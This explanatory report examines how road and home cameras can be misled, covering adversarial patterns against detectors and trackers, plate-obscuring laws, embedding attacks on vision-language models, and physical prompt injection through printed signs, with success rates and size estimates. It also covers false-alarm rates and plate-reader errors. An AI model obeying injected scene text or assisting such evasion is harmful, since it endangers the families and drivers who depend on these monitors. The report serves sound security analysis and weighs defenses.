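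This may be why Swearingen targets the detection step, because a system that doesn't detect a car can't identify its make, model or colour either. The published accounts of his demonstration don't distinguish between detection and vehicle recognition, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy didn't test vehicle recognition. If the detector does find the car, an unusual wrap or frame could make the car easier to trace by adding a visible feature to search for that hardly any other car has.

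### Why a tracker is harder to escape

Road cameras that count traffic, or look for stopped cars and wrong-way drivers, use a tracker to follow each vehicle from frame to frame. The tracker gives every vehicle an identity number. In each new frame, it predicts where each vehicle should be and pairs the prediction with the detected box that fits best. If no box fits, the tracker usually keeps the identity for a while, because a lorry or a lamp post may have briefly hidden the car.

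Suppose a tracker drops a car's identity after 30 frames, or one second, without a detection, and a pattern hides the car in 90% of frames. If whether the pattern works in one frame is independent of the others, the detector will miss the car completely in only about 4% of one-second stretches. In the rest, it finds the car at least once, and the tracker can resume the old identity.

The pattern is more effective if it works from the moment the car enters the picture, because many trackers open a new identity only after several detections in a row. If the tracker requires three, it would open an identity for a car with the same pattern in only about 8% of three-second passes. The true figure is likely to be higher because failures cluster. For example, a pattern that stops working at close range exposes the car in many consecutive frames.

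A plate reader that processes every frame is harder to escape than such a tracker, because it needs to read the plate in only one frame. The same pattern has less than a one in 10,000 chance of hiding the plate in all 90 frames of a three-second pass.

Other attacks leave the car visible but make the tracker get its position wrong. For example, if a car appears 60 pixels wide, a pattern might make the detected box fall 4 pixels further behind it in every frame. Each shift is small enough for the tracker to accept, so it lowers its estimate of the car's speed. After nine frames, about a third of a second, the tracked box is 36 pixels behind, and its overlap with the car is only a quarter of the total area the two cover.

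If the pattern then stops working, the detector reports the car's true position again. A tracker that requires an overlap of at least 0.3 finds no existing identity close enough, so it treats the car as a new arrival. It keeps moving the old identity at the wrong speed until that identity expires or is matched to the car behind. A match joins the two vehicles' histories, and a plate reading or speeding record could then be assigned to the wrong driver.

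Dela Cruz and colleagues warn about this kind of lasting error, and the pattern has to work for only a fraction of a second to cause it. On a real road, however, the printed pattern would have to keep pushing the box in the same direction as the car's size and angle in the picture change. That requirement is stricter than making the detector less confident, and none of the demonstrations with the rim, the stickers or the Toyota tested it.

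### Are such patterns legal?

Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their rim is legal in Texas, based on their own reading of the state's plate law and three court decisions. In one case, the court held that a plate frame is not an "insignia", a category the law restricts. In the other two, the courts held that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the plate's text, but the researchers' rim covers none. By their account, all three cases concerned frames in general, not patterns designed to fool software.

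Their argument has a gap because they quote the law as covering a "coating, covering, or protective substance", but the version in force since September 2023 continues with "or other material" (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 2195*). The law applies when any of these distorts the plate's "angular visibility or detectability". A prosecutor could argue that a rim designed to make software miss a plate is such a material. The driver could answer that the offence concerns a plate that "has" the material, while the rim sits behind the plate and leaves it untouched. Counsel Stack's *Wrong, Fictitious, Altered, or Obscured License Plate* lists no amendment after 2023, so the question depends on this wording.

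The basic penalty in Texas is a fine of up to $200, but the offence becomes a more serious misdemeanour if the owner knowingly made the plate's markings illegible. Jordan's film would be harder to defend than the rim, because the law also covers stickers on the plate that interfere with its readability. A driver could still argue that "readability" means readability to people.

Florida's law deals more directly with cameras. The Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) includes in its definition of an obscuring device one meant to interfere with the "detectability" of a plate's main features or with the ability to record them. Buying or possessing such a device is a misdemeanour, and making or selling one is a more serious misdemeanour. Using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it is a felony. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025)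 also changed obscuring a plate from a noncriminal traffic infraction to a misdemeanour.

Carscoops points out that this definition doesn't depend on whether a person can read the plate, which makes Jordan's sticker legally risky in Florida. Louis Rossmann, a right-to-repair campaigner, objects that the state has effectively criminalised tools for challenging surveillance, even those that leave a car identifiable to people. The definition requires a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device", and it is unclear whether a sheet of printed film or paper counts as one.

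Ordinary plate frames remain legal in Florida. *Obscured License Plates* (Kerner, 2025), a memo from the head of the state's motor vehicle department to police agencies, allows a frame as long as the plate number and registration decal stay visible and officers can tell which state issued the plate. The Texas rim seems to meet these conditions, but the memo doesn't discuss frames with patterns meant to mislead cameras. The statute's wording about purpose could still make such a frame illegal, even if an ordinary frame that leaves the same parts of the plate visible is legal.

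The plate provisions in both states do not cover a wrap on the body of a car. The camera failed to trigger on the Yaris only after its windows were covered too, which is likely to cause problems under other rules. In the Czech Republic, for example, Centrum.cz reports that no rule directly bans wrapping a car in such a pattern, but the front side windows must let through at least 70% of the light.

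## Are cameras that describe scenes in words harder to mislead?

A crib monitor, a crash detector and a plate reader each do one narrow job. Several camera makers now add a vision-language model, which takes images or video and answers in words. Such a model learns from a much wider range of everyday situations than a classifier trained on crib videos, so an altered picture might be less likely to mislead it. But it can also read text in the picture, which gives an attacker a new way to mislead it.

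### What the cameras now do

Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes one such service, which uses the company's Gemini models and is sold in 20 countries. The owner of a Nest camera gets a description such as "dog barking and digging in garden" instead of a label such as "animal detected". The service also includes short descriptions in phone notifications, summarizes the day every evening and lets people search past events in plain language.

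Since 27 May 2026, an event that Gemini detects on camera can also start an action. According to release notes from Google (2026), the household types in an event, such as "Raccoon near trash bin", and chooses which cameras watch for it. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* lists possible actions that include locking a door, arming a security system and turning a camera off. Google warns there that its cameras may not always detect faces, people, packages and animals reliably, because of lighting, weather and the camera's position.

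Amazon's two camera brands, Ring and Blink, both generate written descriptions of video. Ring also offers an alert for unusual events (*Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*). Blink (2026) compares the descriptions of successive clips and, if they seem to belong to the same activity, sends one alert instead of several. This could help an attacker, because a break-in might not trigger its own alert if the model describes it much like a delivery a minute earlier.

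The clearest example on the road is Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, which lets users search footage from video and plate cameras in plain language and can send real-time alerts. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police also use it to look for people, such as a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". Such a search needs a model that links words to pictures, but not necessarily one that writes sentences.

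### How often the models are right when nobody interferes

Wyze, another maker of home cameras, worked with the University of Washington on *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of vision-language models. The researchers collected 1,203 videos from home cameras, mostly by searching YouTube, in seven categories: security, baby monitoring, child monitoring, senior care, pets, wildlife and other. People labelled each video as normal, abnormal or unclear, and the researchers counted the unclear ones as abnormal. They then asked six models whether each video showed an anomaly, without explaining what counts as one.

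The table shows the results. The false alarm rates are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the study.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 26% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 31% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 55% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 64% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 81% | 42% |
| VILA-13b | 46% | 0% | 0% |

VILA-13b, the only open model, labeled every video normal and was 46% accurate because that share of the videos was normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had much higher recall than GPT-4o but also raised far more false alarms. Recall exceeded the false alarm rate by about 40 percentage points for both of these models and for GPT-4o mini, so they differed mainly in how readily they labeled videos abnormal. A family whose camera recorded 30 harmless events a day would get about 12 false alerts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet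 and about two from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Gemini would miss three-quarters of the real anomalies.

Better instructions greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's results. When the researchers defined an anomaly and asked the model for a description and reasons before its verdict, its recall rose from 26% to 64%, while its false alarm rate rose only to about 15%. Adding three written examples brought its accuracy to 76%.

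Some of the apparent errors came from different definitions of what is abnormal. Gemini 1.5 Pro at first classified a video of a cat alone outdoors as normal, and many cat owners would agree, but the benchmark counts an unattended pet outside as an anomaly. A low score on the benchmark therefore does not necessarily mean that a model would miss a fall.

These scores describe models from 2024, not current ones. Google moved its home voice assistant to Gemini 3.1 in May 2026, and today's cameras may do much better. A more recent test, *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, March 2026), still found low recall, though with a small, cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers cut two sets of surveillance video into clips of one to three seconds and asked the model whether each clip showed anything abnormal. They tried 13 wordings of the question,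 most of them written by other AI models.

Without a list of what to look for, the model never flagged more than 18% of the abnormal clips, and with many wordings of the instructions it flagged under 5%. When it did flag a clip, it was usually right. With a list of the anomalies in the dataset, it flagged up to 53% of the abnormal clips in ShanghaiTech and up to 34% in CHAD. Longer and more detailed instructions often did worse than short ones.

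Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can detect the events but can't identify which ones matter. That is plausible for ShanghaiTech, where cycling among pedestrians counts as an anomaly, and a model has no basis for reporting a cyclist unless it is instructed to. The test was also strict in counting a clip as abnormal if even one frame was, so the model could miss the first clip of a fight, detect the next one and still have a recall of only 50%.

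So the wording of an alert matters for a household. "Tell me if someone is lying on the floor" is closer to the guided tests, while a general alert for anything unusual is closer to the unguided ones.

### Making one picture read as another

In a vision-language model, an image encoder (unrelated to the encoder that compresses video) turns a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. A small connecting network translates the embedding into a form that the language model can use, and the language model combines it with the user's question and writes the answer. The language model does not receive the pixels, so if the embedding is wrong, the answer will probably be wrong too.

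Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attack only the first stage. If h is the embedding of the altered picture and h* is the embedding of a picture that the attacker would like the model to describe instead, their attack changes the pixels to reduce

loss = average of (h − h*)²

while keeping every pixel within the perturbation budget. Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers, and that a person on the floor gave (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and an empty room gave (0.1, 0.2, 0.8). The loss starts at about 0.34. If the attack moves the first embedding to (0.2, 0.2, 0.7), the loss falls to about 0.007, and the language model receives almost the same numbers as it would for an empty room. An attacker who doesn't mind which wrong answer comes out can instead push the embedding as far as possible from where it started.

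The researchers, two of whom work at the defence company Thales, tried both versions on 1,000 photographs and four small open models. With a budget of 5% of the brightness range, about 13 steps out of 255, at least 93% of the altered pictures got a description that no longer matched the original. Forcing a model to give one chosen description was much harder, with success rates across all budgets of at most 47% for Granite-Vision, 30% for FastVLM, 25% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. A separate language model judged whether two descriptions meant the same thing, so the figures depend partly on how strict it was.

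An attacker who wants to hide a fall probably needs the harder version of the attack, which produces a specific false description. A random one could be absurd, such as an ambulance in a bedroom, and lead a relative to check the live view. The attacker would want something ordinary, like "person sitting on bed". That may be easier than the 2% to 47% results suggest, because Zini and colleagues paired their pictures at random and often had to turn one thing into something unrelated. A bedroom with someone on the floor already looks much like the same bedroom with someone on the bed.

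Attacking the encoder also takes much less computing than attacking the whole model, because the encoder holds only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four models. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL uses the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version that the researchers attacked, so a company that pays for the larger model may get better descriptions but the same weakness. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) traces much of the problem to this kind of reuse, because the finished model inherits its encoder's weaknesses.

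Gemini's encoder is not public, so an attacker would have to compute the perturbation on another encoder and hope that it also works on Gemini's. Zini and colleagues didn't test this, and they used still photographs with the perturbation added directly. On live video, the attacker would still need access to the stream and a perturbation prepared in advance, as with older classifiers. Little research covers this case. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, only four target video specifically.

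### Written text that the model obeys

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction. The text can be on a sign, a bag or a T-shirt in the camera's view. The attacker doesn't need access to the video stream or the model's gradients. An older action classifier such as I3D is immune to prompt injection because it cannot follow written instructions.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) reports how often this works. The researchers tested ten models of the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Gemini 1, first in two simulators, one of a city and one of building interiors. The models had to answer questions about the scene, plan a task or choose a route. The attacker didn't know what the user had asked. The success rate was above 70% in most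 combinations of model and task and reached 98% in many. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16% to 35%, perhaps because it was worse at reading text in pictures.

The researchers then printed the text and put it in front of a small camera vehicle that was finding its way through an office, along a corridor and down a road. Six models obeyed it 80% to 98% of the time. Poor light did little to prevent this, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night. Distance mattered much more:

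| Distance from the camera | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 81% | 99% |
| 3 metres | 50% | 89% |
| 5 metres | 5% | 36% |

Ling and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell to between 3% and 31% at 60 degrees to the side, although they call the attack highly robust to changes in viewing angle.

The main limit on these attacks seems to be how much of the picture the object fills. In the outdoor simulator, objects that filled 13% of the picture worked 72% to 98% of the time, those that filled 5% worked 0% to 84% of the time, and those that filled 3% hardly ever worked. If a home camera sees 110 degrees from side to side, an object three metres away would have to cover about 2 square metres, the size of a door, to fill 5% of the picture. A sheet of office paper would be enough half a metre from a doorbell with the same lens. A doorbell is therefore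 much more exposed than a camera high in the corner of a bedroom, and an ordinary junction camera is probably safe from anything smaller than the side of a lorry. These estimates are rough, because a sharper camera would make smaller text readable.

The vehicle tests don't show how a monitoring camera would behave. In those tests, the model had to give the vehicle's next move, and an attack counted as successful if a particular word appeared anywhere in the reply. A camera that writes descriptions might repeat the text on the sign, which would alert the family instead of deceiving them. A one-word description would also look odd among full sentences. The risk seems greater when only software reads the answer, as when a home automation needs just a yes or no to decide whether a described event has happened.

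In a small preliminary trial, the researchers gave four models a name and showed them a picture containing a written instruction. All four followed the instruction when it addressed them by that name, two did when it used no name, and none did when it used a different name. A camera maker could perhaps protect its model by giving it a name that nobody outside the company knows, although two of the models would still have followed an instruction with no name in it.

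Ling and colleagues also tried telling the model to ignore text in the scene and using software to blank it out. Every defense they tried reduced the attacks' success rate, and blanking out all text worked best. They consider this a significant drawback because many systems need to read signs, but it would matter very little for a crib monitor or a fall monitor. On the road, the plate reader could receive the original picture while the model that describes the scene receives one without text. Blanking out only suspicious words preserved more information but let more attacks through, because an attack doesn't need obviously malicious words.

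### Are bigger or better models more robust?

Two large benchmarks from 2025 include attacked videos. One of them, *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used 1,523 prompts with such videos to test 19 models that answer questions about video. The questions were about actions, objects, and the objects' attributes, number and positions. Attacks generally made the models less reliable, and the models had most trouble with counting and positions. Within a model family, larger models generally withstood the attacks better.

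Potter and colleagues computed the perturbations on a few substitute models and then tested all 19 models on the same videos. This resembles what an attacker would have to do against a closed product. But a model may have done well only because it differs from the substitutes, in which case an attacker with a closer substitute would succeed more often.

The second benchmark, *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), ranks 23 models, five of them commercial. Wang, Chen and colleagues altered selected frames and tested how well each model then classified and described the video. The three models that ranked highest on the attacked videos are all small, with about 7 billion parameters each. In that ranking, Claude 4 Sonnet came 12th, although it came first in the benchmark overall, and GPT-4o came 18th. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL came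 19th, although it led both rankings for truthfulness on ordinary video.

Here too, larger models ranked higher than smaller ones in the same family. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Video came 5th and the 7-billion-parameter version 22nd, while the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL came 14th and 19th. A buyer choosing between two versions of the same model might therefore prefer the larger one for its robustness. Neither size nor accuracy on ordinary video is much help in comparing the robustness of models from different makers. Ranks also don't show how large the gaps are, so 5th and 22nd place could be a few percentage points apart or many.

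### Broader understanding against a wider target

The best argument for these cameras is that they don't depend on a fixed list of classes. If a monitor classifies clips only as "fall" or "no fall", the attacker has just one boundary to push a clip across. The household can ask a vision-language model any question, and the attacker may not know which one. This should help against attacks designed for a particular question. In a comparison by Ling and colleagues, three earlier attacks that used text in pictures became much less effective when the attacker didn't know the question.

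Unpredictable questions give less protection against the attacks described here. Ling and colleagues' own method worked without access to the question. The encoder attack doesn't depend on the question either, because it alters the image's embedding before the language model combines it with the question. If the altered embedding represents an empty room, "Has anyone fallen?" and "What is Dad doing?" will both get the wrong answer.

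A written description also gives a person something to check, which should help with false alarms. But it may do harm when the system misses an event, because a model that an attacker has fooled may write that the resident is resting. A relative who reads that in the evening summary has less reason to look at the video than one who received no summary.

The descriptions also help attackers. A household member who practises misleading the camera learns more from a sentence about each recorded event than from whether an alert arrives. Google restricts the feature to adults who administer the home's account. This prevents a visitor or burglar from reading the descriptions, but an abusive partner may well be an administrator.

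A weakness in Gemini could affect cameras from several brands. Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home* offers other companies a ready-made design for Gemini-capable cameras, and Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that Google expanded the programme in 2026. However, Google could also fix the weakness for all of these brands at once, whereas a small manufacturer might never fix one in its own classifier.

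None of these studies attacked a vision-language model and an older classifier on the same home or road video, so they don't show which is harder to mislead with altered pixels. Vision-language models can also be misled by text in the scene, a weakness the older classifiers don't have. For now, it is probably safer to have a dedicated fall or crash detector trigger the alarm and to use the descriptions to help people understand it. Written instructions on a sign don't affect a detector that only tracks points on the body, and a perturbation computed for an image encoder may not affect it much. But an attacker who erases the person from the video stream would defeat both the detector and the descriptions.

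## Which wrong outputs do the most harm at home and on the road?

An attack and an ordinary error can cause a camera to give the same wrong output. The harm depends mostly on what people do next and whether anyone else could notice the mistake. At home, the worst failure is usually a missed danger, because nothing prompts anyone to look. With plate readers, it is usually mistaken identity, because an alert can send armed police after an innocent driver.

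The table compares these two failures with false alarms and with a loss of video, in which the picture freezes, goes dark or stops arriving without warning. Each cell gives a likely harm, then who could still catch the error.

| Failure | Crib | Older-person care | Accident detection | Plate reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | Baby falls; a parent within earshot | Resident lies on the floor; the next visitor | Help comes late; a passing driver | Wanted car drives on; usually nobody |
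| False alarm | Broken sleep; a parent who looks | Wasted visit; a carer who checks the clip | Wasted ambulance trip; a control-room operator | Police stop a car that is no longer wanted; the agency that listed it |
| Wrong identity | Alarm about a sibling or a pet; a parent who looks | Fall goes on the wrong resident's record; staff who know both | Crash record names the wrong car; an investigator | Police stop the wrong driver; an officer who reads the plate |
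| Silent loss of video | Every danger missed; a parent who spots the frozen picture | Every fall missed; staff who test the alarm | Every crash missed; an operator who sees the traffic count drop | No readings; an operator who sees them stop |

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list several ordinary causes of wrong outputs: faulty sensors, weather and light that the training data didn't cover, objects the model never learned, and familiar objects in unusual situations. One of their examples is an overturned truck, which a crash detector has to recognise. They treat attacks as a separate cause, but a parent or an operator usually can't tell an attack from an error. The model's confidence doesn't help much, because a model can give a wrong output with high confidence even when nobody has interfered.

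### Missed dangers and the wait for help

If a crib monitor labels a climbing baby as sleeping, the parent carries on with what she was doing. The harm depends on how soon she finds out some other way. She may hear the baby within seconds in a small flat, but it could take much longer if she sleeps two floors away and relies on the app.

The harm from a missed fall also depends on how soon someone checks on the resident. Suppose a resident falls at 11 p.m. and the camera misses it. She waits at most two hours if staff look in every two hours, but eight if nobody comes until breakfast at seven. A family can't assume that staff will notice a fall that the camera misses, since most of the falls in the Parkinson's study described earlier were missing from staff reports.

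After a crash on a busy road, another driver passes every few seconds and somebody will phone for help. On a country road with two cars an hour, the average wait for the first one is half an hour. A crash detector is therefore most useful on quiet roads, where a missed crash does the most harm, and a road authority that tests it only at busy junctions learns little about how well it works there.

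When a plate reader misses a car, the harm is mostly financial, such as an unpaid toll or a stolen car that police don't recover. But a miss can also leave someone in danger, because police use plate alerts to look for missing people and people at risk. Misses are the hardest errors to catch, since nobody knows the car went by.

An attacker can make a miss more harmful by choosing when it happens. Ordinary misses happen at all hours, often with somebody else in the room. An abusive carer would pick a time when he is alone with the victim and responsible for calling for help. Suppose other people notice nine out of ten ordinary misses in time, but none of the misses he arranges. His misses would then do ten times as much harm on average, even if the events were equally serious. This is one reason to expect a high value for r, the harm from a successful attack relative to that from an ordinary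 error, in the equation discussed earlier.

### A frozen picture in a quiet room

A loss of video without an alert has the same effect as a missed danger, but it continues until somebody notices. A camera that disconnects on Monday and reconnects on Friday misses everything in between.

A monitoring failure is hardest to notice in a bedroom. A sleeping baby hardly moves, so a frozen picture may reassure a parent who opens the app. Parents won't suspect a failure from the lack of alarms either, because they expect a quiet night. An operator can notice a failure more easily on the road. If a camera that normally reads 500 plates an hour suddenly reads none, it has obviously failed, whatever the reason.

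The lost-picture warning would catch most of these failures in the home, but it would miss a replayed recording because the video keeps arriving. A clock in the camera's view might help with both, as long as the parent remembers to read it.

### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A camera classifies consecutive 10-second clips, 8,640 a day and 259,200 in 30 days. It wrongly flags one normal clip in a thousand, a false alarm rate of 0.1%. One real danger occurs each month, and the camera has a 90% chance of detecting it (its recall).

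False alarms in 30 days: 259,200 × 0.001 ≈ 259

Real alarms in 30 days: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Share of alarms that are real: 0.9 / (0.9 + 259) ≈ 0.35%

About one alarm in 290 is real. If a parent takes two minutes to check each alarm, she spends nearly ten hours checking for every real one. The classifier labels 99.9% of normal clips correctly, but normal clips outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that nearly all alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the camera could wrongly flag only about one normal clip in 288,000.

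Real products may send fewer notifications than this, because false alarms tend to come in bursts and the software can merge a burst into one alert. But the assumed rate of 0.1% is optimistic. When Zhao and colleagues tested vision-language models on home videos, the lowest false alarm rate for any model that flagged anything was about 6%, although their clips were harder to classify than an average minute of an empty nursery.

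How often the danger occurs matters as much as the quality of the classifier. In the Parkinson's study, the cameras recorded a fall about every 85 hours, and somewhat under half of the alerts were real. If the same system monitored the bedroom of a healthy person who falls once a year, almost all of its alerts would be false. A care home that buys the system because of the study should therefore check how often its own residents fall.

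### Quieter alarms are easier to suppress

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also lowers recall and helps an attacker, who no longer has to push the score down as far to avoid detection.

To calculate how much, suppose also that the scores of normal clips follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of dangerous clips follow the same curve around an average of 4.37. Suppose an attack lowers the score of every dangerous clip by 1. The first row of the table is the camera from the previous example.

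| Threshold | False alarms in 30 days | Recall without an attack | Recall under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 259 | 90% | 61% |
| 3.72 | 26 | 74% | 36% |
| 4.47 | 1 | 46% | 14% |

A family that chooses the last row gets few alarms, and about a third of them are real. But the camera misses more than half of all dangers even without an attack, and 86% of them under a fairly weak one.

Even at the middle threshold, an attacker needs to lower an average dangerous clip's score by only 0.65 to hide it, about half the 1.28 needed at the lowest threshold. In the linear model from the first section, that would roughly halve the required perturbation budget. A supplier who measures an attack's success rate at the factory threshold may therefore understate the rate for families who have raised the threshold to get fewer alarms.

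Only a classifier that separates dangerous clips from normal ones more clearly can reduce false alarms without this drawback. In the example, the two curves would be further apart.

An attacker can also cause false alarms, for example through the Wi-Fi, to get the family to raise the threshold. They will probably blame the camera for the alarms. Once they switch from the middle setting to the highest, the attacker can stop, because the camera will keep missing dangers until somebody changes the setting back.

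A flood of false alerts can also do harm while it is still going on. If a traffic operator needs a minute to check each alert, 60 false alerts an hour take up all of her time. The alert for a real crash then has to wait in the queue, and she may respond too late even if she recognises every false alert as false.

### What parents do with alarms

It is less certain that parents would respond like this. The closest evidence comes from families whose children have epilepsy. A mother in the interview study *'No one's ever said anything about sleep'* was happy that her monitors would stop her missing a seizure. She also reported "loads of false alarms" and an alarm that went off quite often, which can disrupt a parent's sleep. Her complaint matters here because a child with seizures has far more real events for a monitor to detect than a healthy baby does.

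These parents don't seem to rely on the equipment alone. A parent in *‘I Didn't Even Associate the Two Together at All’* described having the camera and the alarm on and still listening. Others said they wanted reassurance but were exhausted by constant vigilance. A family like this would catch many of the dangers that a camera missed, but would lose a lot of sleep. However, interviews can't show how quickly parents respond after many false alarms, and a parent who says she is always listening may sleep through more than she thinks.

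The number of alarms from medical equipment also depends partly on its settings. Herrick, Passarella and colleagues (2022), in *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry*, studied how the settings on home oxygen monitors relate to the number of alarms for babies with a chronic lung disease. Doctors can help choose the settings for these babies, but the owner of a crib camera usually chooses without such help, using a slider in an app.

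Parents of healthy babies often buy a monitor because they fear sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of a baby, usually during sleep. *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome on Facebook*, an analysis of mothers' discussions, found that 10 of the 20 main posts concerned sleep or monitoring devices. Mothers encouraged each other to use the devices to cope with the fear. One brand, the Owlet monitor, came up 112 times.

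The American Academy of Pediatrics (2022) does not recommend using home heartbeat and breathing monitors to prevent SIDS. Paediatricians also worry that parents who trust a monitor may take less care over how their baby sleeps.

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further and told parents not to use unauthorised monitors that claim to measure a baby's vital signs. *Do Not Use Unauthorized Infant Devices for Monitoring Vital Signs* (2025) covers wall-mounted cameras as well as devices that a baby wears. The FDA warns that these devices may fail to detect a change in the baby's condition, that inaccurate alerts may lead to unnecessary treatment, and that parents who rely too much on alerts may delay seeking help. The agency says it knows of no scientific evidence that any baby product now on sale reduces the risk of SIDS.

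The warning gives no figures for how often any of this happens. It also doesn't seem to cover cameras that only label actions, such as the Cincinnati crib monitor, because they aren't presented as measuring breathing or heart rate. But a parent could rely too much on either kind of monitor. A baby who stops breathing may look much like a sleeping baby, so a monitor designed to detect climbing would probably not raise an alarm.

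Regulators seem to have started overseeing these products only recently. The review *Home Cardiorespiratory Monitoring in Infants at Risk for Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* described app-based infant monitors as unregulated in the United States and Europe, and as not properly studied for safety and accuracy. The FDA now requires any device that measures an infant's vital signs to have its authorisation before sale.

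*The Accuracy of a Commercial Wearable Neonatal Home‐Monitoring Device* summarises a test of the Owlet sock, a wearable monitor, in which 12 babies had episodes of low oxygen. For 5 of them, the sock rated at least one episode as normal. A later model did better on false alarms in a test with 66 babies. These results show that a popular infant monitor can miss real danger even when nobody is attacking it. They don't indicate how many dangers a camera would miss, because these devices measure oxygen through the skin.

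No published study appears to have tested an attack on an infant-safety camera. The nearest results are the flicker attack on I3D and the Wi-Fi attack on an ordinary home camera. Wyze's benchmark includes videos of babies, but none were altered to mislead a model. For most families, the better-documented risks are that the camera misses an event without any attack and that people rely too much on the absence of phone alerts.

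### When a plate reader picks the wrong car

Plate readers have a much longer public record of ordinary errors than home cameras do. Their software compares every reading with a hot list, which contains the plates police are looking for, and alerts police in real time to a match. A wrong alert can therefore come from the camera, the list or the rule for matching readings to the list, and each needs a different check.

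The best-documented case of misread license plates is from Roseville, California, where the police department counted 1,427 alerts about stolen cars or cars linked to felonies. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%), and the other 416 were correct. None of the misreadings led to a stop or an arrest.

The police figure of 29% correct alerts covers only readings that matched the hot list, which contain a far higher share of errors than the readings as a whole. Jalopnik misstated this figure in the headline of *Flock Cameras In This California Town*, reporting that the cameras got plates right only 29% of the time.

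Suppose a million cars pass a camera that reads 98% of plates correctly. Eight of the cars are on the hot list, and the camera reads all eight correctly. It misreads 20,000 of the others, and one misreading in a thousand matches a plate on the list, which gives 20 false alerts. Only 8 of the 28 alerts, or 29%, are right. Roseville's result is therefore consistent with cameras that read most plates correctly, though it doesn't prove that Roseville's cameras did.

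Flock Safety, which supplied the cameras, puts their accuracy at more than 96% under optimal conditions, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026). That figure is for individual characters. If each of seven characters has an independent 96% chance of being right, the camera reads the whole plate correctly only 75% of the time. Errors probably cluster in bad photographs, which would raise the share of plates read correctly above 75%, but a buyer should ask for the actual whole-plate figure.

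Flock also blames the way Roseville set up its cameras. They were older models, mounted higher and further from the traffic than the company recommends, and the city had them photograph only the backs of cars to avoid recording drivers' faces. The company says accuracy has since improved greatly. *Policyjne kamery myliły tablice w 7 na 10 alertów. Protesty w USA*, a Polish news report from Interia, says that the police have not confirmed this and that in one week of April 2025 the software had misread 16 of the 17 plates it flagged.

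Roseville avoided wrongful stops because people checked the alerts. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed the car whether the car is still wanted. Officers then have to find the car, read the plate themselves and confirm the number with the dispatcher. The department received only about two alerts a day, and it might not be able to check two hundred as carefully.

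One driver's car set off at least six false alerts because the software misread a 9 on his plate as an 8. He agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be to blame, but the alerts continued. Interia reports that dispatchers came to know the number by heart. That spared him a police stop, but if the car police want passes a camera, the alert will show the same number, and a dispatcher who relies on memory may not check the photograph.

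### Correct readings and wrong lists

The Los Angeles figure concerns a different error, false stolen-car alerts. News reports in 2026 said that almost a third of the city's stolen-car alerts were false. For example, Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives a rate of 32.3% and attributes it to Flock's cameras.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) reports 161 alerts in August and September 2025 in which officers confirmed the plate but later found that the car wasn't stolen. It also reports 337 stolen cars recovered in that period. The 161 alerts are 32.3% of the combined total of 498, a percentage the review itself doesn't give.

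The camera had read the plate correctly in all 161 cases. The review points to slow record-keeping, which can leave a car on a hot list after its owner recovers it. The figures come from cameras mounted inside police cars and supplied by another company, Axon. Flock's cameras in the city are mounted on poles, but officers use Flock's software to search Axon's readings.

The denominator is also doubtful. The alerts concerned 5,911 different plates. Officers recorded no action for 4,575 of them, and nobody knows how many of those cars were really stolen. The 161 cases are 2.7% of all plates, but the true share of false alerts could be much higher. The review's categories add up to more than 5,911, and the review warns that the data are neither complete nor accurate.

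It is also unclear how many of the 161 drivers the police stopped. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* implies that this happened often, and Straight Arrow refers to high-risk stops, in which officers typically draw their weapons and order people out of the car. The review counts 46 high-risk stops, but all of them ended in an arrest. It doesn't report how many high-risk stops involved drivers whose cars turned out not to be stolen. Los Angeles has since let its contract with Flock expire.

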